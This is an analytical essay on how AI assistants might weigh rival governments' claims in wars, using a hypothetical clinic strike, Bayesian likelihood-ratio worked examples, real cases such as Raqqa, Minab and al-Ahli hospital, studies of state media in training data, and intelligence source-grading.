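# Should AI models mirror the epistemic standards of the side they consider more trustworthy?

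## What would it mean for a model to adopt one side's standards?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. People use them to follow the news, including wars, diplomatic disputes and political fights in which the parties contradict one another. To answer a question about such a dispute, an assistant has to settle how far to believe each side. A side here means a party to the dispute together with the institutions that speak for it, such as ministries, armies and state broadcasters. "Belief" means the confidence that the assistant's answers express, whether or not a program has an inner life. Models tend to rate some of these institutions as more reliable than others. It is much less clear whether the assistant should then judge evidence the way the more reliable side does,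 hold both sides to one rule, or disregard who is speaking.

### One clinic, four policies

In a hypothetical case, an explosion destroys a clinic at night, a few kilometres from a front line. By morning, State A's defence ministry has accused State B of firing a missile at the clinic and has published a photograph of a metal fragment. State B's ministry denies this and blames a stray interceptor from A's air defences. No independent investigator has reached the site. In earlier disputes over similar strikes, A's accusations mostly held up and B's denials mostly did not. A user asks an assistant who hit the clinic.

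Under *equal credence*, the assistant believes both sides' claims to the same degree, whatever their track records (how often their past claims of this type turned out to be true). It tells the user that governments A and B blame each other and that nothing favours either account, which doesn't help a user who wanted to know what probably happened. It would give the same answer even if B had denied twenty earlier strikes and investigators had traced all twenty to B.

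People who use language models seem to want them to give more weight to reliable sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 American users, in a sample that matched the population on age and sex, about three principles for handling conflicting information. Most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, and most said they would trust a model less if it broke this principle. But the survey was about conflicting information in general, and the principle is probably harder to accept in a war where the less reliable source is one's own government.

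*Source-blind judging* assesses a claim without regard to who makes it. An assistant that ignored which ministry supplied each piece of evidence might answer that the fragment looks like part of a cruise missile, which favours a missile strike over a stray interceptor, but that the photograph alone does not show who fired. However, the value of most of this material depends on the reliability of the party that supplied it. The photograph shows that a fragment exists, but there is only A's word that it came from the clinic. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) separates verification from testimony. In verification, as with a mathematical proof, readers can inspect the thing for themselves, so the speaker's identity adds nothing. They cannot do this with testimony, which makes up nearly all the evidence about the clinic, so who is speaking, and why, becomes part of the evidence.

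*Symmetric scepticism* means applying one rule of evidence to both sides. The rule might be to weigh a ministry's claim about a strike by its record on such claims, treat a photograph from a warring party as part of that party's claim until someone independent has established where it was taken, and state responsibility as fact only after outside confirmation. The assistant then answers that B probably hit the clinic, because A's accusations of this kind have mostly proved true and B's denials have not, and adds that nobody independent has confirmed it. The strength of that "probably" should be calculated from the two records. Loi's condition for fair attention to sources is that context should "determine inputs but not structure". The records are inputs here, so if A and B swapped records, the answer would reverse.

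*Adopting a side's standards* means using that side's rules about what counts as evidence and who must prove what. Suppose countries A and B are at war and a missile hits a clinic. A's government treats an assessment by its own military intelligence as sufficient proof of an enemy strike, and gives enemy denials no weight. If that assessment blames B, a model that has adopted A's standards because it judged A more trustworthy tells the user that a missile from B hit the clinic.

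On this one strike, symmetric scepticism and adopting A's standards produce answers that differ by little more than the word "probably". They differ more when the accusation runs the other way. A month later, an explosion destroys a clinic on B's side of the line. B accuses A and publishes a photograph of a fragment, and A denies everything. A's government demands more evidence for accusations against itself, such as video of the impact or a report from its own investigators. The assistant that has adopted A's standards therefore replies that the reports are unverified. The assistant that applies one rule to both sides considers B's record as an accuser and A's record as a denier. It may well still lean towards A, but it follows the same steps as before and gives the second photograph the same standing as the first.

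### What "treating both sides alike" can mean

A complaint that an assistant treats the sides differently may be about the rule it applies, how strongly it believes each side, or how it writes the answer. People confuse these, but the same rule can produce different beliefs when the sides' records differ, just as one marking scheme gives different grades to different exam papers. So a user who notices that the assistant believes A more often than B has not yet found anything unfair. Equal beliefs can also come from unequal rules. If A's record is far better than B's, the other evidence is equal, and the assistant still ends up at even odds, it has probably demanded more of A.

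Equal treatment in an answer means equal depth, tone and caveats, which developers' written rules on even-handedness also cover. An assistant can give both accounts the same space, write "says" for both ministries, attach the same warning to each, and still conclude that A is probably right. It can also believe neither side more and yet write that A "reports" while B "alleges". *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared English-language articles from Russian and Ukrainian state media and found that one outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia" while another wrote that Russia "annexed" it. An assistant that borrows either verb has taken a position on the dispute before offering any evidence. There may be no neutral verb, and if there is one, it may be less accurate.

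In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, the political economist Andy Hall describes how chatbots answered questions when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in 2026. He found most of the answers measured, but one ChatGPT answer about why the two countries had attacked relied entirely on Al Jazeera's reporting. Other models put so much emphasis on presenting all sides that they risked leaving users with no clear sense of events. These are single tests from an organisation that is building such evaluations, so they are weak evidence of how common either fault is. They do show that an answer can look balanced while relying on one source, or present every side fairly without helping the user understand what happened.

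### Trusting a side's claims without borrowing its rules

A side can earn a good record on one sort of claim and apply a lopsided standard to another, most obviously to accusations against itself. In its reports on civilian casualties, the US Department of Defense sets a moderate bar, counting cases in which it concludes that casualties "more likely than not" occurred. In the Syrian city of Raqqa, it was stricter in practice. On 20 March 2017 American forces bombed a school that they believed the Islamic State was using. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) recounts that the military had no video evidence of civilian deaths and declared the reports not credible, although its aircraft could not have seen people crushed inside the building. *Civilian Casualties*, an article on the work of RAND's researchers in Raqqa, adds that Human Rights Watch staff went to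 the site, learned that families had taken refuge there, and listed 40 of the dead by name. The Defense Department acknowledged the casualties only after outside organisations had shared evidence from the ground. The researchers saw dozens of cases in which officials wanted a "smoking gun" before they would investigate.

None of this makes American statements about other countries' strikes unreliable. An assistant could reasonably give those statements weight and still refuse to use the military's working test for accusations against the military. Whether that strict test reflected general caution or self-protection depends on whether officials demanded as much evidence for reports of Russian or Syrian air strikes in the same war. The idea of adopting a side's standards is also ambiguous here, because the military published one standard and used another. A model could pick up either, depending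 on whether it learned mostly from the manuals or from the press statements.

The invented clinic has a close real counterpart. On 28 February 2026, in the opening wave of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile struck a girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed 160 children and five staff, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). While responsibility was in dispute, users of X asked Grok, the platform's assistant, about the strike. Some posts blamed a misfired Iranian missile, and others claimed that Iran had confessed. Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *Iran has not claimed responsibility for deadly strike on girls' school*, rated the confession false on 2 March and reported that it was unclear whether the United States, Israel or Iran had fired the missile. More than 120 days after the strike, an Associated Press reconstruction carried by Airwars,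 a group that tracks civilian harm, stated that at least one American missile had hit the school. The US administration had still not directly accepted blame or released the Pentagon's findings.

An assistant that let Washington decide when a claim against American forces was established would have answered "unconfirmed" for four months. One that took Iranian officials' word as proof would have blamed the attackers at once and been right, but that doesn't vindicate its standard, which would have produced the same confident answer if the missile had been Iranian. Under any sensible rule applied to both sides, "unclear" was the correct reply for the first days, and the rule should be judged by whether the reply changed as evidence came in.

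### How an assistant comes to hold views about sources

A model's views about which governments are trustworthy come from several places, starting with its training text. That text includes both what people write about ministries and newspapers and what those institutions publish themselves. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared an open collection of training text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and found long shared passages in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents. That is 1.64 per cent of the collection's Chinese portion, and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest circulated without the state's name on them, so even an excellent rule for discounting state sources would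 not apply to them.

Waight and colleagues gave a small open model, Llama 2 13B, additional training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. For commercial models the evidence is indirect, because outsiders cannot alter their training. Nine annotators compared answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. Waight and colleagues report that the annotators judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. The language of the question therefore matters, and the share of state media in training data varies widely between languages. Li and colleagues estimate that state media makes up well under 1 per cent of English web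 pages in a widely used training collection, 7.8 per cent of Belarusian pages and 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages.

Models' stances on domestic politics also tend to match those in their training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.88 between the two. The study covered only eight policy issues, which is weak evidence for a causal claim, but the match was already present in most models before they were trained to be assistants.

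Developers also choose the text a model is trained on. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose Russian-language training text was specially filtered. The stated reason is that Russian law suppresses dissent on certain topics, so web pages about them over-represent the official view. A developer could apply that reason to every country with such laws, which would make it a rule that treats all sides alike. The same passage also cites a Latvian regulator's decisions restricting Russian state-linked sites. Latvia backs Ukraine in the war, so a developer who simply followed those decisions would be building one side's source rules into the model. Users could not tell from the finished model which approach the developer had taken.

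In *post-training*, developers turn a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This can change which sources the model favors. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by showing them equivalent news stories under different outlets' names and asking which met higher journalistic standards. Two of the models shared the same base but differed in post-training, and their preferences among outlets differed markedly. Loi suggests that this happens because raters sometimes reward a speaker for consistency and sometimes for a damaging admission, and a model that learns from their approval picks up both habits without a rule for choosing between them. Loi concedes that a model's answers alone cannot confirm this explanation.

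Developers can add written instructions that the model receives with every conversation. These are quick to change, but their effects are sometimes crude. Waight and colleagues cite xAI's admission that a change to its response software had steered its chatbot, Grok, towards a specific political topic. Instructions work less well for removing a preference. When Khan and colleagues told models to disregard their preferences for certain sources, the preferences mostly persisted. A developer who wants a model to judge text without regard to its source would do better to delete the source names than to tell the model to ignore them.

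Finally, many assistants search the web and write their answers from the pages they find. Li and colleagues gave four models from 2024 state media articles and asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media the model had read. Pooling articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which the study used as its yardstick. Reading both sides therefore did not give the models a way to weigh them. Treating Wikipedia as the truth is also a decision about whom to trust.

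Better material can also help. ASL19 counted three mentions of Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, in Grok's replies on the day before the attack on Iran, 147 on the first day of the war and 214 on the second. The replies drew on Factnameh's findings about the Minab footage. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Because all the false stories came from those three states, a model that had simply adopted Western governments' standards could have scored as well as one that applied a common rule. A test would distinguish the two only if it included a falsehood from a government the model trusts.

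A model applies the same mixture of these influences to everyone who asks. In June 2025, Michigan Public reported on an analysis of more than 100,000 posts from the first three days of the war between Israel and Iran in which users asked Grok about the conflict. Asking a different assistant may not provide much of a second opinion, since Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences among sources tend to rank them in a similar order.

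## How far should a side's record change belief in its next claim?

An assistant that holds both sides to one rule still has to turn each side's track record into a degree of belief. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that gives the belief someone should hold after receiving new evidence. It is simplest to apply to odds. A belief of 0.5 is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and a belief of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4 to 1. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

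*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, illustrate it with a new pregnancy test. The makers try the test on many women, wait to learn who was pregnant, and calculate the rate of positive results among those who were and those who were not. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the ratio. The same method works for a government's accusations about who fired, provided someone eventually establishes who did.

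### One rule, two answers

In the clinic case, suppose that belief in B's responsibility starts at 0.5, before anyone speaks. (All the clinic figures are hypothetical.) Past investigations show that A accuses B in 90 per cent of the incidents B caused and in 20 per cent of those it did not cause. A is therefore 4.5 times as likely to accuse B if B is responsible (90/20). An accusation from A moves the odds from even to 4.5 to 1, which raises belief that B hit the clinic to 0.82.

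A month later B makes the same accusation against A, about the clinic on B's side of the line. B accuses A in 90 per cent of the incidents A caused, but also in 60 per cent of those A did not cause. The ratio is only 1.5, and belief rises from 0.5 to 0.60. Using the same rule and starting point for both sides, the assistant believes A's accusation 22 points more than B's. That difference is the *warranted gap*, the part of a difference in belief that the sides' track records justify. Both ministries accuse the other side equally often when it is guilty, so the gap comes entirely from how often they accuse it when it is innocent.

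The share of a side's past accusations that proved true is a simpler measure, but it also depends on how often the enemy is guilty. Suppose A had caused 80 per cent of the incidents on B's side of the line. With B's likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds that an accusation by B was true would be 4 × 1.5, or 6 to 1, so 86 per cent of its accusations would be true. B would score higher than A's 82 per cent without being any more careful. Using this share as the base rate for a side's next claim and then multiplying by the likelihood ratio as well would count the record twice.

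### Denials and admissions

B denies hitting the first clinic. It issues denials in 80 per cent of the incidents it caused and 95 per cent of those it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.84 and belief in A's accusation falls from 0.82 to 0.79. Strictly, these rates should cover only incidents in which A has accused B, since governments rarely deny what nobody has alleged. The denial has little effect because B would probably have issued it whether or not it hit the clinic.

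The assistant treats any government that denies at those rates the same way, including A. A denial is worth more when it comes from a government that often admits its strikes. If A denies 95 per cent of the strikes it did not carry out but only half of those it did, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.53. The probability that A hit the second clinic then falls from 0.60 to 0.44, so the assistant now leans towards A's account. It would have leaned towards B's if B had the same history of admitting strikes.

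Now suppose that A has said nothing and B announces that its own missile went astray. This is a statement against interest, meaning one that could harm the speaker. B makes such admissions in 15 per cent of the incidents it caused and 0.5 per cent of those it did not. An admission is therefore 30 times as likely if B caused the incident, which raises belief that it did from 0.5 to 0.97. Even without the philosophical case for crediting such statements, the distrusted side's admission is much stronger evidence than the trusted side's accusation. B doesn't admit most of its strikes, but its admissions are strong evidence because it so rarely makes false ones.

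The result depends heavily on that 0.5 per cent. An armed group that gains prestige from attacks may claim some that it did not carry out. If its rate of false claims were 5 per cent, the ratio would be 3 and belief would reach only 0.75. An assistant also has to establish that the admission took place. Iran's supposed confession to the Minab strike, for example, never happened.

### What outside evidence does to the gap

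Suppose a satellite company with no ties to either government publishes images of each site, and each set of images is twenty times as probable if the accusation is true as if it is false. For A's accusation, the odds become 4.5 × 20, or 90 to 1, and belief reaches 0.99. For B's, the odds become 30 to 1, and belief reaches 0.97. The gap between the sides shrinks from 22 points to 2. How far to trust each ministry matters most in the first hours or days, when there is little other evidence.

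A mistaken view of a source also does less harm as independent evidence accumulates. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow simulated the harm of misjudging evidence in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (2018). Drawing on that work, Hahn and colleagues note that beliefs still converge on the truth when a hearer misjudges the strength of each item, as long as the items are independent and the hearer knows whether each one supports or undermines the claim. An assistant that has adopted A's standards can lose this protection. If it calls the satellite images unconfirmed whenever they implicate A, its belief about the second clinic never changes.

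### What each policy costs

Squared error is a common way to score beliefs. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false claim as 0, then squares the difference between the stated belief and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Hahn and colleagues point out that updating by Bayes' rule minimises the expected squared error when the likelihoods are known. For instance, a belief of 0.82 in A's accusations scores 0.18² in the 82 per cent of cases where A is right and 0.82² in the rest, which averages 0.149. The table compares four policies on the accusations alone, before any denial or outside evidence.

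| Policy | Belief in A's / B's accusations | Error on A's | Error on B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated belief | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.149 | 0.240 |
| A's own standards | 0.98 / 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.490 |
| Blanket doubt | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Equal credence at the average | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.161 | 0.252 |

Calibrated belief, in which stated confidence matches how often the claims prove true, does best in both columns. On A's accusations alone, A's near-certainty beats blanket doubt, so an assistant tested only on those would seem to gain from adopting A's standards. But it does badly on B's accusations, which it almost entirely dismisses although 60 per cent of them are true. Over equal numbers of accusations from each side, A's standards average 0.33, worse than the 0.25 of an assistant that never takes a view.

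The last row weakens the case that track records are indispensable. An assistant that gave every accusation a probability of 0.71, whoever made it, would have an average squared error of 0.21, against 0.19 for the calibrated one. With records like these, ignoring the speaker adds little error, while overconfidence adds a great deal. Ignoring the speaker would add more error if the records were further apart. Squared error also gives equal weight to wrongly blaming a government and wrongly clearing it, which people deciding whether to retaliate would not.

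A's figure of 0.98 follows from taking A's word about the quality of its own evidence. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes partial trust as a weighted mixture of two accounts of how informative the evidence is. The source's own account gets a weight equal to the degree of trust, and an alternative account gets the rest. Suppose A's ministry says its analysts blame B in 98 per cent of the strikes B carried out and in 2 per cent of those it did not. Complete trust in that account gives a belief of 0.98. A hearer who gives it a weight of two-thirds, and treats A's word as a coin toss for the remaining third, arrives at 0.82. In this sense, adopting a side's standards of proof is a case of complete trust.

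### When distrust confirms itself

All of this assumes someone has checked enough past claims to supply the rates. In many disputes nobody has, and a hearer may then judge the source by how plausible its statements sound. Hahn and colleagues call this expectation-based updating, while outcome-based updating relies on checked results. For example, if a stranger says the Earth is flat, the hearer becomes very slightly more inclined to believe it and much less inclined to trust the stranger.

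Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann gave this habit a precise form in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares their model with a rival one by Erik Olsson. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either always right or answers at random, and the hearer does not know which. A hearer might think these two possibilities equally likely and give a claim a probability of 0.1. If the claim is true, the source asserts it with probability 0.75, because a reliable source certainly would and a random source would half the time. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.25, because only a random source could assert it. The source is therefore three times as likely to assert the claim if it is true, so hearing the assertion raises the hearer's belief in it from 0.1 to 0.25.

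The same statement also lowers the hearer's trust in the source. Before the statement, the probability that the source was reliable and the claim true was 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. The probability that the source was a coin-flipper and would say yes was 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The statement rules out every other possibility, so trust falls from 0.5 to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or 0.17. A second hearer, who began with the same trust but gave the claim a probability of 0.9, ends with a belief of 0.96 and trust of 0.64.

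Suppose the source then makes a second claim, on a new subject, to which the first hearer again gives a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.9. The first hearer's belief in the claim rises only to 0.13, and their trust in the source drops to 0.04. The second hearer's trust rises to 0.76. When the source makes a third claim, about which both are undecided, the first hearer's belief rises from 0.50 to 0.52 and the second's from 0.50 to 0.88. The two hearers started with equal trust, heard the same statements and checked none of them.

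The first hearer may be right. If claims of this sort are true one time in ten, a source that keeps making them probably is unreliable. But this reasoning goes wrong when the 0.1 itself comes from distrust, for instance because the hearer learned what was plausible from the source's enemies. Language models are at risk of this error because they learn what is plausible and who is reliable from much the same text.

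Independent agreement can restore trust in a source that has made an unlikely claim. If a second source, also at even odds of being reliable, makes the same claim, the first hearer's belief in it rises to 0.50 and trust in the original source recovers to 0.33. A third raises belief to 0.75 and returns trust to its starting level of 0.50. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found this pattern in people. Participants trusted a source less after an unlikely report, trusted it more as others agreed, and lowered their trust again when they learned that the sources had a shared background.

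### Simulations, experiments and replies

Expectation-based updating is a poor substitute for a record. Merdes and colleagues simulated hearers who each received ten reports from one source, with 1,000 runs for every combination of source accuracy and base rate. Some hearers adjusted their trust after each report, using either Bovens and Hartmann's model or Olsson's, which allows for a source that is consistently wrong. Others kept their trust fixed at 0.66. All three kinds of hearer were almost equally accurate. None could identify a systematic liar, because they began by mildly trusting it and their only evidence about it was the consistency of its reports. Telling the hearers the true base rate helped those using Olsson's model to spot unreliable sources, but large errors remained.

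Judging sources by the plausibility of what they say can also split a group that starts out in full agreement. Hahn and colleagues simulated networks of 30 to 90 hearers, all undecided about one claim, who occasionally received evidence from the world and sometimes heard their neighbours' opinions. They counted a network as polarised if, after 50 rounds, at least one member gave the claim a probability above 0.999 and another gave it one below 0.001. Isolated hearers with fixed trust never polarised. Judging sources by plausibility produced some polarisation even among isolated hearers, talking to neighbours produced more, and the two together could produce more than the sum of their effects. Polarisation was worse in larger networks.

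In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities whose members sometimes expect those who disagree to be trying to mislead them. Evidence from the other camp then moves their beliefs away from what it supports. When such a community split, its members' confidence in the disputed claim ended above 0.99 or below 0.01, and they became less and less likely to return from these extremes. An assistant that treated everything a distrusted ministry said as evidence of the opposite would make this mistake, unless the ministry were wrong more often than chance.

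Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that people judge sources by what the sources say. It is harder to establish whether partisanship makes this tendency worse. In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025) had 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans read about a fictional politician. One prosecutor accused him of taking a bribe, and a second then said no bribery had occurred. Readers lowered their rating of the accuser by 18 points out of 100 when the politician belonged to their own party, and by 10 when he belonged to the other.

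Readers' belief in the bribe rose by seven to nine points after the accusation and returned to its starting level after the correction, whichever party the politician belonged to. These changes were close to what Bayes' rule predicted from the readers' own estimates, although the initial rise was too small. Sanna and colleagues add that readers had thought a bribe unlikely when the politician was on their side, so their harsher verdict on the accuser may be an ordinary response to a surprising claim, with no partisan motive.

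The main reason not to treat polarisation as proof of bias is that the simulated hearers' only goal was accuracy, and under some conditions the strategy did make them more accurate. *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) similarly traces confirmation bias to a short cut in reasoning. The cause of polarisation is also disputed. Olsson, and separately Pallavicini and colleagues, had argued that groups polarise because their members weigh the same evidence differently. Hahn and colleagues reply that their networks polarised even when everyone trusted everyone equally, because neighbours passed the same evidence around and counted it more than once. If they are right, groups could still polarise without distrust.

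The simulations suggest that an assistant should base trust on checked outcomes, and use a modest, fixed level of trust where no outcomes have been checked. Lowering trust in a ministry merely because its claims sound unlikely adds little accuracy and risks the spiral described above.

### Allies that repeat one another

Two of A's allies now announce that B hit the clinic. If each had reached that conclusion independently, with a record as good as A's, the ratio would be 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 91, and belief would be 0.99. If both are repeating A's briefing, belief should stay at 0.82. Most allies fall between these cases. An ally that backs A's accusations 95 per cent of the time when they are true and 90 per cent of the time when they are false multiplies the ratio by 1.06, which raises belief to 0.83.

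*Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* (Young, Madsen and de-Wit, 2024) gives a simple example of the same effect. Each of three newspapers has a 0.2 chance of being wrong. If three people read the same paper, the probability that all three are misled is 0.2, compared with 0.008 if each reads a different one. The case for invading Iraq in 2003 relied significantly on claims about biological weapons fabricated by one informant, code-named Curveball, and the officials who repeated those claims were all relying on him.

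People can make this correction when they know how independent the sources are. Young and colleagues told 351 British participants that three commentators thought a politician guilty of a scandal and three thought him innocent. They described one trio as having similar news sources, ideologies and backgrounds, and the other as having different ones. The varied trio shifted opinion by 9.3 points on a 100-point scale and the similar trio by 3.9, so participants moved towards the verdict of the group that seemed more independent. But participants had been told how similar each trio was, and in a real dispute they would have to find out for themselves who had copied whom.

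Distrust can reinforce itself here too. In simulations by Young and colleagues, the less plausible a group's shared claim seemed, the more the hearer concluded that its members depended on one another. Someone who already doubts B will tend to think that B's allies are just repeating what they heard, while A's are independent witnesses. An assistant can guard against this by asking what each ally on both sides saw for itself.

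### Records that mislead

A side with a long record of honesty may still lie when it has something to gain. Madsen and colleagues separate two parts of reliability, the ability to give accurate information and the intention to do so. A carpenter knows about wood but may recommend the wrong kind to sell surplus stock. A's false-accusation rate of 20 per cent could be an average over occasions when its intentions differ. Suppose A has a strong reason to blame B for one in five of the incidents B did not cause, perhaps because A's allies are about to vote on sending arms. If A makes a false accusation in 80 per cent of those incidents and in 5 per cent of the others, the average is still 20 per cent. But an accusation made just before the vote should be believed with a probability of only 0.53, and one made at any other time with a probability of 0.95. The overall figure of 0.82 is wrong for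 both. An assistant should therefore look at each side's record on claims with similar stakes, including the trusted side's.

Short records are also unreliable because a few cases leave the real rate uncertain. The 20 per cent might rest on ten incidents, in two of which A wrongly accused B. That result would be unsurprising whether A's real rate were 10 per cent or 40 per cent, but belief in A's next accusation should be 0.90 at the lower rate and 0.69 at the higher. More checked cases would narrow the range, but wars produce few of them. A fair rule must also apply the same starting assumption to every government with a short record, so that a friendly one does not begin with more credibility than a hostile one.

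If B's leadership changes, its ministry may become as careful as A's or carry on as before. Someone who thinks these equally likely should put its false-accusation rate at 40 per cent, halfway between A's 20 and B's old 60, and raise the probability that its next accusation is true from 0.60 to 0.69. Keeping the old rate indefinitely would punish the new ministry for its predecessor's conduct, but if the old rate were discarded at once, any government could clear its record by reshuffling its staff.

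A side's track record is useful only if someone other than that side has checked its past claims. A record compiled from the American military's own early assessments, for example, would have counted its mistaken dismissal of the deaths at the Raqqa school as correct.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services have long tried to judge a source's record separately from the merits of a particular report. Their best-known method is the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. An officer gives the source a letter, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, and the information a number, from 1 for confirmed by other sources to 5 for improbable. F and 6 mean that the officer cannot judge. A new source therefore gets an F rather than an E, so that a missing record isn't treated as a bad one.

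The code allows an E1, a true report from a source with a terrible record, and an A5, an improbable one from a source that is usually right. In practice, officers mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. They seem to let the source's letter influence the number, although they are instructed to grade the two independently. In the 1970s, the US Army studied how captains interpreted the grades and found that only about a quarter treated the letter and number as separate. Most assumed that a reliable source meant accurate information, though the number affected their judgement of a report's truth more than the letter did. Individual captains were fairly consistent in the probability they assigned to a grade, but they differed widely from one another.

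Analysts do better when someone else has already assigned both grades. In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated an E1 report as more likely to be accurate than an A5. For less extreme mixed pairs, they gave the two grades about equal weight. When asked how trustworthy the information was, however, they favoured the better source every time. The analysts saw only the codes, not actual reports, so the experiment does not show how they would treat an E1 report from a government they disliked.

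Complete separation may be the wrong goal anyway, since a reliable source's report is more likely to be true. The code's greater weakness is that it does not specify how to combine the two grades. The Army researchers recommended replacing them with one number for how likely a report is to be true, based on all available information, including the source's record. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) keeps both elements but has the analyst rate the message's credibility first and then adjust that rating for the source's reliability.

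## When should it matter who is making the claim?

The Admiralty code grades a report separately from its source because a report can have merits that do not depend on who sent it. Readers can judge some claims, such as mathematical proofs, on those merits alone, so it would be a mistake to mark down a sound proof because B's ministry published it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, gave this idea its usual name in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). The reasoning starts from why an expert's opinion is evidence at all. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who meet those arguments come to believe the claim. A hearer who knows only what the expert believes has to work backwards, from the belief to the probable existence of good arguments, and from those to the truth of the claim. A hearer who has seen and understood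 the arguments can skip the first step. In symbols, where the bar means "given":

*P(claim | argument, speaker) = P(claim | argument)*

Once someone has heard the argument for a claim, knowing who made it no longer changes how likely the claim is to be true. But someone who knows only who made the claim can still learn a lot from the argument.

The equation assumes that the hearer can follow the argument and has all of it. An expert may know of contrary evidence that the argument leaves out, and some steps rest on judgement that takes decades to acquire, so the speaker's authority should still count for a little even after a full technical argument. In a war the speaker also chooses what to publish, and a ministry with ten photographs of a site may release only the three that help it.

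### What a hearer can and cannot inspect

The weight of A's photograph of the metal fragment still depends on how far A can be trusted. Suppose that fragments of B's missiles turn up at 60 per cent of the sites B hit and at 3 per cent of the sites it did not. An investigator who finds one in the rubble has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises belief in B's responsibility from 0.5 to 0.95. A hearer who sees only A's photograph must also allow for the chance that A brought the fragment from somewhere else. If A does this in 10 per cent of the incidents B did not cause, a photograph appears in 13 per cent of those incidents. The ratio drops to 60/13, or 4.6, and belief rises only to 0.82.

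Real disputes usually involve both evidence that outsiders can inspect and evidence they have to take on trust. On 17 October 2023, during the war between Israel and Hamas, an explosion killed many people sheltering in the grounds of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, blamed Israel. The Israeli military blamed a misfired rocket from Islamic Jihad, another Palestinian armed group. Human Rights Watch (2023) could not visit the site, but its researchers measured the crater from photographs. It was about 90 centimetres long, 60 wide and at most 40 deep, too small for the large bombs Israel was dropping on Gaza. A video filmed 160 metres away also recorded the sound of a munition with a motor. The researchers concluded that the explosion came from an apparent rocket of a kind Palestinian groups commonly use, that a large air-dropped bomb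 was highly unlikely, and that they could not determine who had fired.

Anyone with the photographs and the skill can repeat that measurement, so it hardly matters who made it or which side it helped. But a reader has no way to recount the dead, and can only ask how each source would know the toll and what it stood to gain. DeBre (2023), in *What is Gaza's Ministry of Health*, recounts that the ministry reported 500 dead within an hour and 471 the next day. The director of the hospital that received the victims said about 250. VOA (2023) reported that American intelligence agencies put the toll at the low end of a range from 100 to 300, but that the agencies did not explain how they arrived at it. Human Rights Watch could not corroborate the ministry's figure, which seemed out of proportion to the visible damage.

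How a party handles the evidence matters too. A witness told Human Rights Watch that employees of Gaza's interior ministry had taken all the shrapnel. A Hamas official promised to show the remnants to the world. Another later said that the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water", although substantial parts of a munition usually survive. Someone who judged claims without considering their source would have to ignore all of this, because it concerns who holds the evidence and what they did with it. If a party could prove its case but doesn't, that is some reason to doubt it. The same would apply to Israel if it withheld drone footage of a disputed strike.

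### Loi's two constitutions

Loi offers the most developed proposal for deciding when to consider who is speaking. Loi proposes that developers write an "epistemic constitution", a set of explicit norms for how models form and express beliefs, alongside the ethical principles they already write. Without one, Loi argues, a model can defend ignoring an argument's source in one conversation and defend considering it in the next, with no criterion for choosing.

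Loi contrasts two ways of writing such norms. The *Platonic* approach, named after the philosopher Karl Popper's critique of Plato, assumes that correct reasoning has a fixed character which designers can specify and certify. By default it treats the source as a distraction. The *Liberal* approach, which has nothing to do with party politics, privileges no standpoint and lays down procedures instead of conclusions. Loi draws here on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that human reasoning evolved for persuading others and judging their arguments, and that it works best in groups whose members can object. Loi accepts the Platonic default for proofs and other material open to inspection, but prefers the Liberal approach for testimony.

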